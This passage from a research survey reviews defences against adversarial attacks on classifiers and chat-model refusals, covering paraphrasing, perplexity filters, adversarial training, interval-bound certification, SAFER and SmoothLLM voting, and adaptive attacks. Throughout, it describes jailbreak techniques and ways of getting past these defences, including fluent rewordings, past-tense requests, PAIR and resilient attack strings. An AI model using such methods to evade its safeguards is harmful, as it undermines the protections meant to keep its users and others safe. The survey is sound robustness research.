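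Some attacks work through a request's meaning, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. A question about how people did something in the past is still about the past after paraphrasing, and a persuasive request still contains its reasons. Paraphrasing also lowered the measured quality of replies to harmless requests, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco.

Retokenization was less effective. When requests had no added string, splitting their words raised Vicuna's compliance from 6% to 11% and Guanaco's from 31% to 33%, but lowered Falcon's from 78% to 73%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse only normally tokenized requests. This is direct but weak evidence that broken words alone can prevent a refusal, since the changes were small and went in both directions.

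Jain and colleagues also tried rejecting improbable text. A language model computes the average of −ln p over the tokens in a prompt, where p is the probability it gave each token based on the preceding ones. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.0001 contributes 9.2, so a meaningless string raises the average. The filter caught nearly every optimised string, but it also rejected 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked each prompt in short pieces.

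They therefore recommend keeping the flagged prompts and applying another defence to them, such as paraphrasing. If paraphrasing lowers quality by 10% and is applied to only 6% of harmless prompts, the average loss across harmless prompts is 0.6%. The combination would still miss a fluent rewording, because the text isn't improbable enough to be flagged, and would do little against the phonetic misspellings that Aswal and Jaiswal tested.

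### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked texts with their correct labels. Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly collected misspelt reviews that fooled BERT and trained it on them until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. Accuracy after one edit rose from 45.8% to 47.0%, but accuracy after two edits fell from 24.6% to 20.2%. The model had learned the misspellings in its training data but failed on misspellings of other words.

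In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added four copies of each film review to the training data, with random words swapped for synonyms. This raised a convolutional network's accuracy under a genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%. Nearly two-thirds of reviews were still misclassified, because a few random copies cover very few of the combinations of swaps the attack can search.

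Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), which mainly tested classifiers, using attacks that add tokens to the text. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in a task that compared the lengths of two words.

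In Howe and colleagues' one test of refusals, each larger Qwen2.5 chat model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, resisted attacks better than the one before. They think this is because the models had received safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it. But in Vega and colleagues' study, the largest of the three Phi 3 models was the easiest to attack with random deletions.

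With adversarial training, larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Howe and colleagues then compared how fast the costs of attack and defence grow. If D is the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker's computation A needed to keep the success rate constant grows roughly as

A ∝ D^s.

If s were 0.5 (a hypothetical value), a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. On spam, s was below 1 for every model size tested, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. But attacks on larger models also took more compute to begin with, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually give the defender the advantage. That is an extrapolation from classifiers, and it is unknown whether it holds for refusals.

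Adversarial training is harder on a chat model because optimising one attack string could take hours. Jain and colleagues instead trained on harmful prompts written by people, each paired with a refusal. After Alpaca was trained further this way, its compliance with ordinary harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but its compliance with requests that had an optimised string attached fell only from 96% to 95%. When they also trained the models not to produce sample harmful answers, the models began repeating words such as "cannot" in reply to almost everything.

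Later experiments trained models on attacks closer to those they were meant to stop, and did much better. For example, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests taught it to refuse new ones, though it also refused more harmless requests. The protection may not extend far beyond the attacks in the training data. R2D2's extra training against gradient-guided strings did almost nothing to stop past-tense requests.

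### Proving that no swap works

If one search finds no successful attack, a better search might still find one. Certified robustness rules out every attack within a defined set of changes, but checking every change is rarely possible. A sentence of 20 words with five options for each word, including the original, has 5²⁰ versions, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Testing a thousand versions per second would take about 3,000 years. The typical IMDB review in Jia and colleagues' study had 10³¹ permitted versions.

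Jia and colleagues avoid testing every combination of word swaps one by one by calculating limits on how much any combination could change the classifier's score. Suppose a classifier represents each word by two numbers, with "superb" at (2.0, 1.0), "terrific" at (1.8, 0.6) and "splendid" at (1.2, 1.4). Whichever of these words the attacker picks, the first number lies between 1.2 and 2.0 and the second between 0.6 and 1.4. The method, interval bound propagation, carries such ranges through each layer of the network to get a range for the final score. If that whole range is on the correct side of the decision threshold, no combination of permitted swaps can change the label.

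The ranges can be too wide. Suppose the classifier adds the two numbers, subtracts 2 for the rest of the review, and answers "positive" if the result is above 0. The three words give results of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the label never changes. But the ranges also include the combination (1.2, 0.6), which matches none of the words and gives −0.2. The method therefore can't certify this review, even though the classifier is safe on it.

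Jia and colleagues reduce the problem by training the network to keep its ranges narrow. The training minimises

(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper limit on the loss after any permitted swaps),

where κ sets the weight of the second goal. Their best network was provably correct on every permitted version of 74.2% of IMDB reviews. The genetic attack left it correct on 75.0%, so its true accuracy against the worst swaps lay between the two figures. Ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The errors that remained were mostly close decisions. The network had been more than 70% confident in the correct label in only 14% of them, compared with 92% for a network trained normally.

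Giving each group of synonyms a shared code, as Jones and colleagues do for similarly spelt words, would have been simpler, but chains of near-synonyms can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that linking every word to its neighbours would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Interval bounds also work for single characters. The method in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) has a certified accuracy of 74.9% on film review sentences against up to three character replacements, according to *Robust Encodings*. Neither version scales to BERT, because the ranges widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this growth is exponential and eventually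 makes the ranges useless.

The main problem with applying these proofs to chat models is that a proof needs a defined set of changes, and better bounds wouldn't solve that. For a film review, letting any word become one of its near-synonyms is a narrow but sensible definition. But an attacker can change a request to a chat model in any way the model can still interpret, and a list of options for each word can't cover all of those changes.

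A chat model's output is also harder to certify. A certificate for a classifier covers one label, but a certificate for a refusal would have to cover every reply the model might write and include a judgement of whether each was harmful. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful even for translation, where the output is also text.

A filter can have a narrower guarantee. Robey and colleagues, whose own defence is described below, mention work by Kumar et al. (2023) that runs a filter on parts of a prompt as well as the whole. If the filter flags a harmful request by itself, it will also flag the request with a string added to the end, because one of the parts is the request without the string. To cover endings of up to 20 tokens, the filter would check 21 versions of each prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover rewordings of the request, and each extra part is another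 chance to flag a harmless prompt.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it works with BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a review, replaces each word in every copy with a random choice from a list of related words, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often. An attacker who changes "superb" to "splendid" also changes the list the random replacements come from. If the two lists are nearly the same, the copies will be too, and the vote can hardly change.

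Let q be the smallest share of a word's list that also appears in the list of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, the share of votes for a label can move by at most

d = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L),

where L is the number of words. The label is certain to survive if its lead over the runner-up is more than 2d. For a review in which only two words have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8, d is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. A vote of 90% to 10% has a lead of 0.80, more than the required 0.56, so no swap can overturn it. A vote of 75% to 25% might not survive.

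Even in a 200-word review, d often stays well below 1, because all the words in a small group of linked synonyms have the same list. Their overlap is 1, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 91% to 20.1%. With smoothing, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews. They used enough random copies to estimate the vote at a chosen confidence level. Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from being able to use BERT. On a convolutional network, smoothing certified 81.16%, only slightly more than the 79.74% they measured for interval bounds. On Amazon reviews, smoothing certified 24.92%.

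Choosing the lists involves the same compromise as choosing Jones and colleagues' groups. With at most 20 words in each list, the convolutional network was 88.47% accurate on ordinary reviews and had a certified accuracy of 65.58%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%. With 1,000, the random replacements destroyed so much meaning that both figures fell, to 67.54% and 65.13%. The certificate also depends on a fixed table of synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so it doesn't cover the looser synonyms that TextFooler normally accepts.

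*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts the vote to chat models. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and collects a reply to every copy. A judge labels each reply as complying or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the replies from the majority, so it returns a harmful answer only if more than half of the replies comply.

These random changes are much like the ones Hughes and colleagues used to attack models. The difference is that an attacker needs one compliant reply, while the defence needs a majority of refusals. Suppose the model refuses each copy with an independent probability of 0.9. An attacker who sends nine copies gets at least one answer 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). A vote over nine copies needs at least five compliant replies, and the chance of that is

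Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 9,

which is about 0.0009, or 0.09%. The attacker could still submit the request to the voting system again and again. A thousand attempts would succeed 59% of the time, though the service would have had to generate 9,000 replies.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that every request has the same 10% chance of being answered. The program alters the copies of a request independently, but 10% may be an average over requests with very different chances. In the extreme case, a model might answer every copy of 10% of requests and no copy of the rest. Then 10% of requests would be answered, whether through nine separate tries or through the vote.

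Voting also makes the model's more likely response even more likely. If the model has a 60% chance of complying with each copy, it will comply with a majority of nine copies 73% of the time. An attacker can therefore look for a rewording that the model usually answers, such as the past tense for GPT-4o, and random typos are unlikely to undo it.

Robey and colleagues tested a defence that copies a prompt several times, randomly replaces characters in each copy, and takes a vote over the model's responses. Without the defence, optimised strings succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack that uses one language model to rewrite a request until another answers it. It reduced PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Changing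 a few characters stops an optimised string from working, but a model can still read a fluent request with typos.

The mathematical guarantee in *SmoothLLM* depends on that fragility, because it assumes that an attack string stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If k is 5, the attack fails in nearly every copy and the vote almost always ends in a refusal. Unlike Ye and colleagues' certificate, which holds for any attack within the synonym table, this guarantee holds only for strings with the assumed weakness. An attacker could search for a string that still works after more changes, or use an attack that doesn't need such a string.

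Typos in every copy also make ordinary answers worse. On questions about everyday physical situations, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed. Robey and colleagues suggest answering the original prompt whenever the majority vote is "not harmful", and report that this keeps quality high without losing much robustness. The fix as described is puzzling, because if the copies of an attacked prompt lead to refusals, the program would then answer the attacked prompt itself and give the user the harmful reply.

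*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rewrites each copy of the prompt without changing its meaning, instead of adding typos, and reports a better balance between robustness and quality than other defences on three models and three attacks. These copies are easier for the model to read but, like paraphrases, they should also preserve an attack that depends on the request's meaning.

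### Attackers who know the defence

An attack designed for an undefended model may fail against a defence that it could defeat with small changes. Researchers therefore use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. For a classifier and a fixed set of changes, three measures always come in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against the worst permitted change ≤ accuracy under a particular attack.

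Jia and colleagues proved that their classifier's accuracy would stay at or above 74.2% under any attack within their rules, and measured 75.0% under the attack they ran, so a stronger attack within those rules could lower it only slightly further. Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser has no proven minimum, only results against particular attacks. On film review sentences, accuracy was 75.0% with one typo per sentence and 53.2% when Jones and colleagues allowed one in every word. Most published tests of refusals also show only what certain attacks achieved, without establishing a limit on what a better attack could do.

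The early adaptive tests on chat models were encouraging but limited. Robey and colleagues couldn't compute gradients through their defence, which uses random typos and a vote, so they optimised attack strings against a smoother approximation and tried them on the real defence. These worked no better than ordinary attack strings. The defence may have been strong, or the strings may just have transferred badly from the approximation, as they often do between models.

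Jain and colleagues attacked their own defences, with mixed results. When they searched for strings that were both effective and probable enough to pass the filter, the search mostly failed on both counts. The paraphraser was easier to defeat. With access to its weights, they found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string intact, though this would be harder without that access. They concluded that such defences might work better for text than they had for images, because searching over text takes so much computation, but warned that better search methods could change this.

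*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Blocking most of a fixed set of older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand new ones, even if the test was carefully run.

The improvements Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1 and, in 2026, for Claude Sonnet 5 don't show how the models and the filters around them would perform together against a persistent attacker. To show that, a developer would have to report how often attackers who knew the safeguards succeeded within a stated number of tries, with the filters on and off, and how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked.
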